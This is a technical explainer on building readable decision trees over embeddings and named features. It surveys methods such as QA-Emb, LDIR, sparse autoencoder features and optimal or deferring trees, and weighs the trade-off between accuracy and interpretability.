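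A correlation of 0.72 is also too weak to support a reliable name for a split. If A49 and greenness both follow bell curves and a tree splits A49 at its median, labelling the upper side "greener than most fields" would be wrong for about one field in four.

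## Ways to give a tree inputs that can be read

The researchers in Morocco tried to name existing coordinates. Others build inputs that have names from the start, or search an embedding for directions that people can name. Some keep the inputs as they are and change what the tree's nodes test.

### The same task with two kinds of split

An online shop wants to send each customer message to either its payments team or its general team. For each of six labelled messages, it has an embedding and a language model's answer to one question about the message.

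| Message | Coordinate 412 | Does the text mention a refund? | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please refund my order. | 0.15 | yes | payments |
| I want my money back for the lamp. | 0.11 | yes | payments |
| When will my refund arrive? | 0.09 | yes | payments |
| The lamp works well, thank you. | 0.05 | no | general |
| Where is my parcel? | −0.02 | no | general |
| Do you sell blue lamps? | −0.08 | no | general |

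A tree can separate the teams with "coordinate 412 > 0.07" or with "does the text mention a refund?" Either test alone sorts all six messages correctly, so the two trees are equally accurate and equally easy to follow. But a manager who reads the refund question might object that complaints about double charges also belong with the payments team, and add a question about them, which the manager couldn't do from reading the coordinate test.

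Then a customer writes, "You promised to pay me back for the broken lamp." The language model wrongly answers that the message doesn't mention a refund, so the tree sends it to the general team. A supervisor who reads the path but not the message will believe that the customer didn't ask for money. If coordinate 412 is 0.03 for this message, the other tree makes the same mistake, but "coordinate 412 ≤ 0.07" doesn't mislead anyone about the customer.

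Another customer writes, "You charged me twice," and the language model wrongly answers that the message mentions a refund. This time the error sends the message to the right team. If the model often makes this mistake, the split actually tests whether a message is about payments, and the tree is more accurate than it would be with correct answers. Measuring the tree's accuracy therefore wouldn't reveal that the split's label is false. Finding that out requires comparing the answers with the messages, which is easy for this question but impossible for coordinate 412.

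### Embeddings made of answers

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh et al., 2024) introduces QA-Emb, a method that builds embeddings entirely from such answers. It asks a language model a list of yes-or-no questions about a text and records each answer as 1 or 0. Training means choosing the questions. For a study of how the brain responds to language, GPT-4 generated 674 questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. A linear regression then used the answers to predict brain scans of three people listening to stories.

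The predictions correlated with the scans 26% better than those from an older readable embedding with 985 coordinates, each of which records how often words occur near a particular word. They did 5% better than BERT's and 7% worse than those from the best of several LLaMA models. Most of the questions were unnecessary. For one listener, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 coordinates of the older embedding. The brain data also provided an outside check on the labels, because the question about physical settings had large weights in regions that neuroscientists already associated with places.

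The main drawback is that each question takes a separate call to a language model, or 674 calls for every text. A trained tree would need far fewer, since it uses only the answers on one path. Benara and colleagues cite Tree Prompting, a 2023 method that arranges prompts in a decision tree. But growing a tree on 10,000 texts with all 674 questions would still take 6.74 million answers. To reduce the number of calls, Benara and colleagues trained a single RoBERTa model to predict every answer at once. The average correlation with the scans barely changed, from 0.114 to 0.113, although RoBERTa's yes-or-no answers matched the language model's only 88.5% of the time.

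Brain predictions can be accurate despite these errors because each one combines many questions and many stretches of text. Errors matter more in a tree, where one wrong answer puts a text on the wrong branch. If mismatches were independent and equally common for every question, all the answers would match in 0.885³ = 69% of cases on a path of three questions, and in 54% on a path of five.

The language model's answers can also be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested four models on 54 classification tasks and found fairly high accuracy on average, but it was close to chance on the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" to most of them. A tree that split on this question would mostly be testing whether a text looked quantitative. Current models would probably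 make fewer mistakes, but a company with millions of messages to process may still choose a small, cheap model.

### Thousands of questions in a hierarchy

General tasks such as search need more questions than a single brain study does. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its questions into four levels. The researchers used a dense embedding to sort 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then divided each cluster into five, and repeated this until they had almost 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, GPT-4o mini wrote ten questions that should get a "yes" for texts inside it and a "no" for texts outside. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, the levels had 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions, from most general to most specific.

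A reader who faces too many specific questions can replace each one with a more general question from the level above. This shortens the explanation but can change its meaning. In the paper's example, a question about whether the information relates to health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" The two questions would have different answers for a text about health insurance. For many pairs of levels, more than two-thirds of the specific questions implied their replacements, according to a program that tests whether one sentence implies another.

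When a new text arrives, a small network for each question predicts the answer from a dense embedding of 1,024 numbers. Each network has eight hidden units and was trained on a language model's answers for only 100 texts. This takes little compute because no language model has to read the new text. A person can read the question at each split in the tree, but the answer is computed from embedding coordinates that have no names. For the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", the network for "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" predicted "yes".

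Each network outputs a probability, and a cutoff turns it into a yes or a no. The embeddings performed best with a cutoff of about 0.3, which counts an answer as "yes" even when "no" is more than twice as likely. Oda and colleagues warn that a low cutoff can produce a "yes" where a person would say "no". The cutoff with the best scores may therefore produce less reliable labels.

### Similarity to example texts

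A coordinate can also record how similar a text is to an example. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) selects 200 or 500 "anchor" texts from a large collection by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the text farthest from those already chosen, so that the anchors cover a wide range of subjects. Each coordinate is the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and an anchor's. This requires embedding the text once and computing a few hundred dot products, with no questions to write or answer.

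A threshold on this coordinate is an oblique split on the scaled embedding, with the anchor's vector as the weights. Rotating the embedding doesn't change cosine similarities, so a tree on these coordinates would keep the same rules. The tests also keep their meaning after retraining if the similarities between texts change little. Gan and colleagues' least-squares coordinates for 20 words had a similar purpose, but a coordinate could be negative for a word close to the one in its label.

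An anchor's weakness is that a reader has to guess which aspect of it matters. If the anchor is "Please refund my order", the message "Please cancel my order" may score higher than "You promised to pay me back" because the wording is nearly the same. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a paper title about recognizing names in text had a similarity of 0.53 to an anchor about predicting students' emotions from tutoring dialogues. A split at 0.5 would count that title as similar, though it has nothing to do with students or emotions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to an anchor is less explicit than an answer to a question.

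The table compares these embeddings with AnglE, the dense model that Wang and colleagues used to compute the similarities shown here. The QA-Emb results are for a general-purpose version with predicted answers. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between columns.

| Embedding | Coordinates | Sentence similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (dense) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
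| QA-Emb, general version | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| LDIR | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |

Embeddings with readable coordinates lose relatively little accuracy on sentence similarity and clustering but a lot on search. BM25, an old method that matches words, scored 43.2 on the search tasks, well above any of the question-based embeddings. Benara and colleagues found the same pattern in their search test, although adding 2,000 questions to BM25 improved it slightly. These scores come from comparing whole embeddings, so they don't show how accurate a tree would be.

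Wang and colleagues also estimated how much a person would have to read to see why two sentences are similar, by counting the questions answered "yes" for both. The average was 1,467 for the general version of QA-Emb and 449 for an earlier method with 9,614 questions. For LDIR with 500 anchors, they kept only each text's strongest similarities, which left 14 shared anchors but lowered the similarity score from 82.8 to 75.9.

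A person reading a path of five tests has to understand at most five questions, however long the full list is. But if the list is long and its questions overlap, the training algorithm has many nearly equivalent splits to choose from, so a small change in the data could easily produce a tree with different questions.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A list of questions covers only what its author thought to ask. Sparse autoencoders find features in a model's own vectors, and people then name those features. SPINE did this for word vectors, and researchers now apply the method to vectors inside language models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes the steps for a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics.

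1. Run articles through the classifier and save the 768 numbers that represent each token at one layer.
2. Train an autoencoder to rebuild these vectors from 6,144 features, with only eight active for any token.
3. Run the articles again and record each article's highest value on each feature.
4. Read the passages with the highest values and name the feature. One of them responded to sports statistics.

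A tree could then split on the values from step 3. Naming thousands of features would take a long time, so Kerrigan and colleagues rank them by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and mistakes. For example, a user can rank features by how often the classifier mistakes a science or technology article for a business one among the articles that activate each feature.

Five doctoral students tested the tool, and some said they could not interpret certain features. The short passages it displayed sometimes left out the context that had activated a feature. A user who copied a passage into the test box could get different values because the rest of the article was missing. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that better autoencoders would produce fewer unclear features.

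In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduced ClassifSAE, an autoencoder method designed for classifiers. It trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the language model's predictions from some of the features, and it penalizes features that are active for too many sentences. They tested it on seven language models and four data sets, with 20 features each time. To measure how much the features captured, they rebuilt the model's internal vector from them and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the range of averages over the seven models.

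| Method | Predictions preserved | Sentences where a feature is active | Predictions changed by removing an active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 94–100% | 100% | 2–4% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 89–98% | 18–45% | 2–16% |
| ClassifSAE | 96–98% | 8–10% | 10–18% |

Independent component analysis (ICA), an older and simpler method, preserved more predictions than the standard autoencoder on all seven models, and more than ClassifSAE on six. This supports the objection that simple baselines can match sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues' finding that plain neurons explained a model's behaviour just as well also supports it.

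For a tree, it also matters whether a feature divides the sentences in a natural way. A ClassifSAE feature is inactive for about 90% of sentences, so a split can test whether it is active. Sentences that shared an active feature were much more similar in meaning with ClassifSAE than with ICA. That comparison is unfair to ICA, though, because its components are never exactly zero, so every component counted as active for every sentence. A threshold near the end of a component's range could have picked out a more coherent group. The results also don't show how well a tree would do with the 20 features, because Le Bail and colleagues fed the rebuilt vectors back into the language model.

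The features may change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which different random starting points led to substantially different sets of features. A tree trained on one set would have no obvious counterpart in another. The paper also cites work on absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over some of its cases. For example, a feature for sport might be inactive in articles about tennis if tennis has its own feature, and a tree that split on "sport" would send those articles down the wrong branch. Stępień and colleagues therefore train the features with class labels, which ties each one to known categories from the start.

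### A feature's name is a hypothesis

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) checked the names it gave to features in Claude 3 Sonnet in two ways. It first proposed a description, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", from the passages that activated a feature most strongly, then had another model rate from 0 to 3 how well the description fitted many activating passages. It also changed the feature's value to see whether Sonnet's output changed as the description implied. The features in this detailed test were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so good results for them don't show that most features have accurate names.

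Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that naming a feature from the passages that activate it shows only a correlation. They instead used the model's weights to calculate which words a feature makes more likely. A feature passed their test if its top ten words had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few words. On average, 24% of features passed in the smaller of two Gemma 2 models and 26% in the larger. Switching off a feature that passed usually changed the top word's score far more than switching off a comparable feature that failed.

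More than a quarter of the features may be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's features passed each part of the test by design. The share passing all three parts would be 12.5% if the parts were unrelated and 50% if they were equivalent. A meaningful feature, such as one for sarcasm, could also fail because it doesn't favour any particular group of words. But the test shows that many features lack the simple word-based meaning that a short label suggests.

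### A tree and a linear model on the same concepts

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, trained trees on features extracted from a network that recognized bird species in images. Their method, TreeICE, uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the network's internal values as sums of a few patterns with no negative amounts. Each pattern is a concept, and its average strength over the image becomes one input to the tree. The label at a node is the set of five images that score highest on its concept. From these, a person might conclude, for example, that the concept stands for a yellow body.

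The paper compared the tree with a linear model on the same kind of concepts and averaged the results over different numbers of species and concepts.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.75% | – |
| Linear model | 88.50% | 88.93% |
| Tree | 78.67% | 78.71% |

The linear model had an advantage because it reused the network's final weights, while the tree had to learn its rules from the network's predictions. But with only five concepts, the linear model's scores sometimes fell to 20% or lower, while the tree's stayed above 50%.

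Mutahar and Miller also ran an online experiment in which each participant saw explanations from only one of the two models. After three practice examples, participants predicted the network's answer for six images and rated their confidence and satisfaction. Mutahar and Miller concluded that the tree was more interpretable. Since both groups worked with the same kind of concepts, the result supports using a tree instead of a list of weights. But the tree disagreed with the network on about one image in five, and for those images the tree's path explains an answer the network didn't give.

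### Changing what a node tests

One oblique split, which tests a weighted sum of inputs, can replace a long series of threshold splits, but it is hard to read when it has hundreds of weights. Training a sparse oblique tree penalizes the weights so that most become zero.

In *Learning Interpretable, Tree-Based Projection Mappings for Nonlinear Embeddings*, Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán trained a tree to place newsgroup posts on a two-dimensional map. The inputs were statistics for 1,000 words and two-word phrases. One node had non-zero weights on only six words, including "gun", "turkish" and "israeli", and another used only the word "center". The largest node used 81 of the 1,000 terms. Its label lists "game", "hockey" and "team" on one side and "space", "government" and "israel" on the other, so the node seems to separate sport from other subjects. But the label shows only 14 of the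 81 terms, and the other 67 could determine which branch a post takes.

This approach works well because the inputs are words. On an embedding, a short list of weights would refer to unnamed coordinates, and the test might also be inaccurate. If a concept is spread evenly over 768 independent coordinates, as in the earlier calculation, a test on 77 of them is right only about 60% of the time. A test on all 768 is exact but has too many weights to read.

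Neural-backed decision trees, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2020, split by comparing the input with class vectors instead of testing single coordinates. The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector for each class, and the classifier predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the layer's input, x. The method groups classes with similar vectors into a tree and gives each group the average of its members' vectors. At each node, x goes to the branch whose vector has the larger dot product with it. If the branches have vectors a and b, x goes to the first branch when (a − b)·x > 0, which is an oblique split.

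Suppose the class vectors are (3, 1) for cats, (3, −1) for dogs and (−4, 0) for trucks. Cats and dogs form a group with the average vector (3, 0). For an image with the vector (1, 0.5), the group scores 3 and trucks score −4, so the image goes to the group. There, cats score 3.5 and dogs 2.5, so the answer is "cat". If we name the first node "animal or vehicle?", we are basing the name on the classes below it. The node might instead detect indoor backgrounds if most of the training photographs of cats and dogs were taken indoors. We could test this with photographs of a new class, such as elephants outdoors, by checking which branch they take.

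### Splitting an embedding by named features

*EmbeddingTree* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds a tree that splits on named features, using the embedding to choose the splits. Its main example comes from the payment company Visa, which had applied word2vec to card transactions, treating merchants as words and customers as documents. The tree covered about 72,500 merchants in four cities. The researchers also knew each merchant's city, type of business and number of transactions.

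At each node, the algorithm projects the embeddings onto the single direction along which they vary most. It then tries each yes-or-no feature, such as "is the merchant in Los Angeles?", and fits a bell curve to the projected values of each resulting group. If the groups have s and N − s merchants, variances v₁ and v₂, and shares w₁ and w₂ of the total, the score is

−(s/2) log(2πv₁) − ((N − s)/2) log(2πv₂) + s log w₁ + (N − s) log w₂

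The feature with the highest score becomes the split. The variance terms favour features that divide the merchants into compact groups.

The tree split on city first, so location had the strongest influence on the embedding. Within Los Angeles the next most important feature was the type of business, while in Chicago it was the number of transactions. These labels are more reliable than predicted answers or interpreted concepts because they come from records. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using the tree to give a new merchant a starting embedding. The merchant's known features lead to a leaf, and its starting embedding is the average for the merchants already there.

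However, the tree can only describe the parts of the embedding that the named features cover. One leaf held 471 Los Angeles merchants of the same type with similar numbers of transactions, yet their embeddings formed two clusters. Most merchants in one cluster took payments through the company Square, while those in the other did not. The payment service wasn't among the features, so the tree couldn't split on it, and the researchers saw the difference only when they plotted the leaf.

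## What benchmarks show about accuracy and transparency

A tree with readable inputs can use only the information in those inputs, so using them may reduce accuracy. The size of the reduction depends on the data and on which models we compare.

### Two views of the trade-off

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2018) replied in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the conflict is often a myth. Rudin argued that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data have "naturally meaningful features".

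One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:              predict arrest within two years
else if age is 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences: predict arrest
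else if more than three prior offences:       predict arrest
else:                                         predict no arrest
```

The rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. But experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, so a rule list that matches it might still be less accurate than a trained black box. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies in which black boxes and readable models were about equally accurate for many definitions of reoffending.

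A readable model can also help people improve the data, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed data can't measure. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that included dispatchers' notes and cable accounts from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could comment on the readable models, and their comments helped the team find mistakes in the data, which led to larger gains.

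Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems, in which the inputs don't determine the answer. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release. Recognizing objects in images isn't noisy in this way, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language.

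### Finding the best small tree

Rudin's other objection is that Breiman judged all trees by CART, the greedy method he helped to invent. A better tree of the same size may exist even if CART can't find it. An optimal sparse tree is the one that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of training error.

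For example, suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions. We want to use the positions of the two switches and whether it is dark outside to predict whether the light is on, based on 16 invented observations.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | Times dark outside | Times not dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | off | 1 | 3 |
| up | down | on | 3 | 1 |
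| down | up | on | 3 | 1 |
| down | down | off | 1 | 3 |

The greedy method splits on darkness first, which lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.375. Splitting on either switch wouldn't lower it, because the light is on half the time whichever position that switch is in. After the split on darkness, splitting on one switch still doesn't help, so a greedy tree of depth 2 gets only 12 of the 16 cases right. The best tree of depth 2 uses only the two switches and gets all 16 right with four leaves. A greedy tree of depth 3 also gets all 16 right, but it needs eight leaves, so at λ = 0.01 it scores 0.08, against 0.04 for the optimal tree.

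Trying every tree soon becomes impossible. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than 600 billion ways to fill the seven tests of a full tree of depth 3. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work. If D is a set of cases and d is the number of levels left, the fewest possible mistakes are

best(D, d) = the smaller of
- the mistakes of a single leaf
- the minimum, over all tests t, of best(D where t is true, d − 1) + best(D where t is false, d − 1)

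The program can solve the two branches separately, so it doesn't have to pair every left branch with every right branch. It also stores each result for reuse, since "dark, then switch 1 up" selects the same cases as "switch 1 up, then dark". For the 50 inputs, this leaves about 240,000 candidate splits to check. Further shortcuts rule out branches that can't beat the best tree found so far.

van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 real data sets. Programs can now find optimal trees for data with hundreds of thousands of cases, while a well-known 2017 method could finish only with about 100 cases or a depth of two. On average, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate. Without a depth limit, the greedy trees matched or exceeded the optimal trees' accuracy as the data grew, but they always remained larger,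 as in the hallway example.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether the greedy trees had a depth limit. They also found that optimal trees overfit less than greedy ones if researchers tuned the size of both. So the main advantage of an optimal tree is that it is compact. These results compare only single trees, so they don't show that either kind matches an ensemble.

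### Why noisy data favour simple models

Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of cases and another on 10%. If we flip a random 20% of the labels, an error rate e becomes e + 0.2(1 − 2e), so the two rates rise to 23% and 26%, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the better model's error rate also rises, from about 0.7 to 1.3 points. The better model still has the lower error rate, but the smaller gap and larger standard error make its advantage harder to detect.

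*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise leads people to simple models. Noise makes the measured loss more variable, which widens the gap between training and test performance. An analyst who notices the gap chooses a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the possible models performs nearly as well as the best one, so a very simple model is more likely to be among them. Breiman had called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect.

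Semenova and colleagues proved parts of this argument under particular assumptions and tested other parts. When they added label noise to four data sets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. On 19 data sets, simpler model classes had a larger share of good models. But simple models can also succeed for reasons other than noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that nearly any method does well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little noise.

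How noisy a problem is depends on the inputs as well as the labels. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so a model given only word counts can't tell the favourable review from the unfavourable one, although a person reading the full text can. If every model trained on word counts reaches the same accuracy, that may be because the counts leave out information needed to do better. Rudin's argument can therefore justify using a simple model on given inputs, but not the choice of inputs.

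### One tree against an ensemble

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) compares a carefully optimized tree with XGBoost. The tree's training method looks further ahead than CART but doesn't guarantee the best possible tree. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five divisions of the data, for seven of the paper's 17 data sets. The averages in the last row cover all 17. The hybrid uses small trees for at least 75% of cases and XGBoost for the rest.

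| Data set | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on healthy ageing | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Home-equity loans | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Adult income | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Phishing websites | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Spam email | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Wine quality | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.9 |

The single tree was 1.8 points less accurate than XGBoost on average. It was within one point on six data sets, including the poll, where it was slightly more accurate, and more than two points behind on another six. These results partly support both Breiman and Rudin. On the poll and the loans, where XGBoost also made many mistakes, an ensemble added little accuracy. On wine quality, the single tree made 16.6 mistakes per 100 cases and XGBoost made 11.4, a difference that could matter a great deal in a medical application.

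### Passing difficult cases to a black box

The hybrid in the table is a multistage defer tree. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers the case to the next tree, and the last tree can defer to XGBoost. Training penalizes mistakes, deferrals and extra splits. For each later tree, training gives full weight to the deferred cases. Other cases get less weight the further they are from the deferred region, but ignoring them entirely could lead to overfitting. On a bicycle rental data set, training produced two trees with 13 leaves in total, three of which deferred to XGBoost.

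Heile and colleagues' trees came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets when allowed to defer about 40% of cases. Existing hybrid methods had to defer most cases to do the same. When deferral was limited to 50% of cases, the average number of tests per case was at most 7.5 on any data set.

However, the cases that the tree defers to the black box, which come without an explanation, tend to be the difficult ones. Heile and colleagues report that the black box's error rate on these cases can be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the others. If a lender used such a model, most applicants would get a readable reason, but those whose applications were hardest to judge might not.

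Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, use a single tree that can defer. Their simplest method grows an ordinary CART tree, then decides separately for each leaf. If a leaf holds n training cases, it defers them when

(black box's mistakes) + λn < (mistakes of the leaf's majority class)

Here λ is the penalty for leaving a case unexplained. Suppose a leaf has 60 spam messages and 40 ordinary ones, and the black box misclassifies 10 of the 100. With λ = 0.2, the total penalty for deferring to the black box is 10 + 20 = 30, which is less than the 40 mistakes from predicting "spam", so the leaf defers. With λ = 0.35, the total penalty for deferring is 45, so the leaf predicts "spam".

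They compared this method with an exact search and with a version of CART that considers deferral while the tree grows. Over 15 data sets, the average scores were within 0.6 points of each other. Those averages exclude three artificial problems that, like the hallway light, defeat greedy splitting, and the exact search did better on those. The close results don't contradict the larger study of optimal trees, because a hybrid can defer the cases that a poor split leaves mixed together. With the exact search, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.1% when the minimum share of cases the tree had to answer rose from 25% to 75%.

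Schwartz and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of 200 bird species. A network predicts 112 readable concepts, and a tree of depth 8 either classifies the species from these concepts or passes the image to a second network that works from the pixels. The hybrid was as accurate as a standard system that feeds the predicted concepts into a small network with about 60,000 parameters, and the tree classified 57% of cases without the second network. This is a good result for readable inputs, though mistakes in the predicted concepts can still make a path through the tree misleading.

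### Readable models that are not trees

Additive models, like trees, are an alternative to black boxes. An additive model has one curve for each input and adds up the curves' values, so a person can look at the curve for age and see how the prediction changes with age. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) fitted one in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

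| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Four black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The researchers tuned all four black boxes, which were a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network and a support vector machine. The additive model achieved 96% of their improvement over guessing. But the black boxes' score of 0.917 is an average over the four, so the gap between the additive model and the best black box on each data set was probably larger. All the data sets had named features, and the researchers left out tables dominated by yes-or-no columns.

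Additive models miss interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. The hallway light is an extreme case, because moving switch 1 turns the light on or off depending on switch 2. No sum of separate effects can predict the light, but a tree with four leaves predicts it perfectly. The choice between a tree and an additive model depends partly on how important interactions are.

A particular model can be unreadable even if models of its type are usually readable. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) introduced decision complexity, defined as the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. In practice, they count all the nodes of a tree and all the connections of a network.

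| Model | COMPAS | Adult income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| CART tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Network with 100 hidden units | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

On two of the three data sets, the CART tree had higher decision complexity than the network, which supports Lipton's warning about large trees. But decision complexity is a better guide to the effort of reading a whole model than of checking one answer. A tree with 779 nodes has 390 leaves, so if it were balanced, a path would have about nine tests. The network uses all 700 connections for every answer.

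Jo and colleagues also measured accuracy when a model has to treat groups similarly, for example by predicting a high income equally often for men and women. At the same level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 points more accurate than their optimized trees. The trees had a depth of at most 3, and many searches at that depth ran out of time, so better trees may exist. The optimized trees also reached disparity close to zero, which the other methods rarely did.

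### Trees and networks on named features

Neural networks and tree ensembles such as XGBoost are both black boxes to a reader, so we can't infer much from XGBoost's accuracy about how much accuracy is lost by replacing an ensemble with a single, readable tree.

In 2022, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree ensembles were more accurate than neural networks on tabular data. By late 2026, transformers for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICLv2, were more accurate than boosted trees on many tasks. Heile and colleagues measured the 1.8-point gap against XGBoost, so a single tree may be further behind the best model now available.

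Even a better network may gain little accuracy on noisy data. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, who built credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac. He reported that a scorecard, which adds up points for an applicant's characteristics, slightly outperformed a network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it normal for noisy data. The small gaps on the poll and the loans are consistent with Rudin's view.

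### Word counts against embeddings

With text, the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of model. The spam data in the table above consist mostly of word and character frequencies. On these inputs, a single tree scored 2.7 points lower than XGBoost. That gap doesn't include any accuracy lost by reducing the messages to frequencies, because both models used the same inputs.

Search gives an idea of how large that loss can be. On the search tasks described earlier, the dense AnglE embedding scored 13 points higher than BM25, the word-matching method. This makes sense, because a person who searches for "money back" may want a page that says only "refund". In Benara and colleagues' brain study, the best LLaMA embedding also scored about 35% higher than the one based on word counts.

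Neither study trained a tree, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a tree would lose on a classification task. The loss is probably small when single words identify the class, as they often do if the classes are sport and business. It is probably larger when word order matters or when people express the same idea in many ways. Adding word pairs such as "not good" recovers some of the order and keeps the inputs readable, but makes the list of inputs much longer.

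Named features can match or outperform an embedding on data other than text, as Ma and colleagues found when they predicted crop yields in new regions. A test set from the training region would not have shown that advantage.

### What a tree on an embedding has to beat

A fair test of a tree on an embedding also includes a linear model on the same embedding. The linear model uses all the coordinates at once, so it can draw a diagonal boundary that a tree would have to approximate with many threshold splits. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on text embeddings, logistic regression beat CatBoost, although CatBoost received only part of each embedding. CatBoost is an ensemble of trees, and a single tree would probably do worse.

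The linear model's weights are no easier to read than the tree's thresholds, since both refer to unnamed coordinates. The tree takes fewer steps to evaluate, which may justify a small loss of accuracy when someone has to check that a computer applied the rule correctly. If nobody needs to trace those steps, there is little reason to prefer a less accurate tree.

The other model is a tree on readable inputs, such as word counts, table columns or answers to questions. If it is nearly as accurate as the tree on the embedding, it is the better choice for anyone who wants to understand the decisions, because its tests refer to things a person can understand. If it is much less accurate, the difference shows how much accuracy a person would give up for readable tests. PEACH compares a tree on an embedding only with a large network, which leaves out both alternatives.

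The online shop from the earlier example could combine them by using a small tree to test whether a message mentions a refund or a double charge, and passing unclear messages to a linear model on the embedding. A supervisor would then have a readable reason for each message the tree sorted, and would know which messages had none. The bird experiment suggests that such a hybrid can work, but the shop would still have to measure how many messages the tree could sort and how often its tests gave the right answer.
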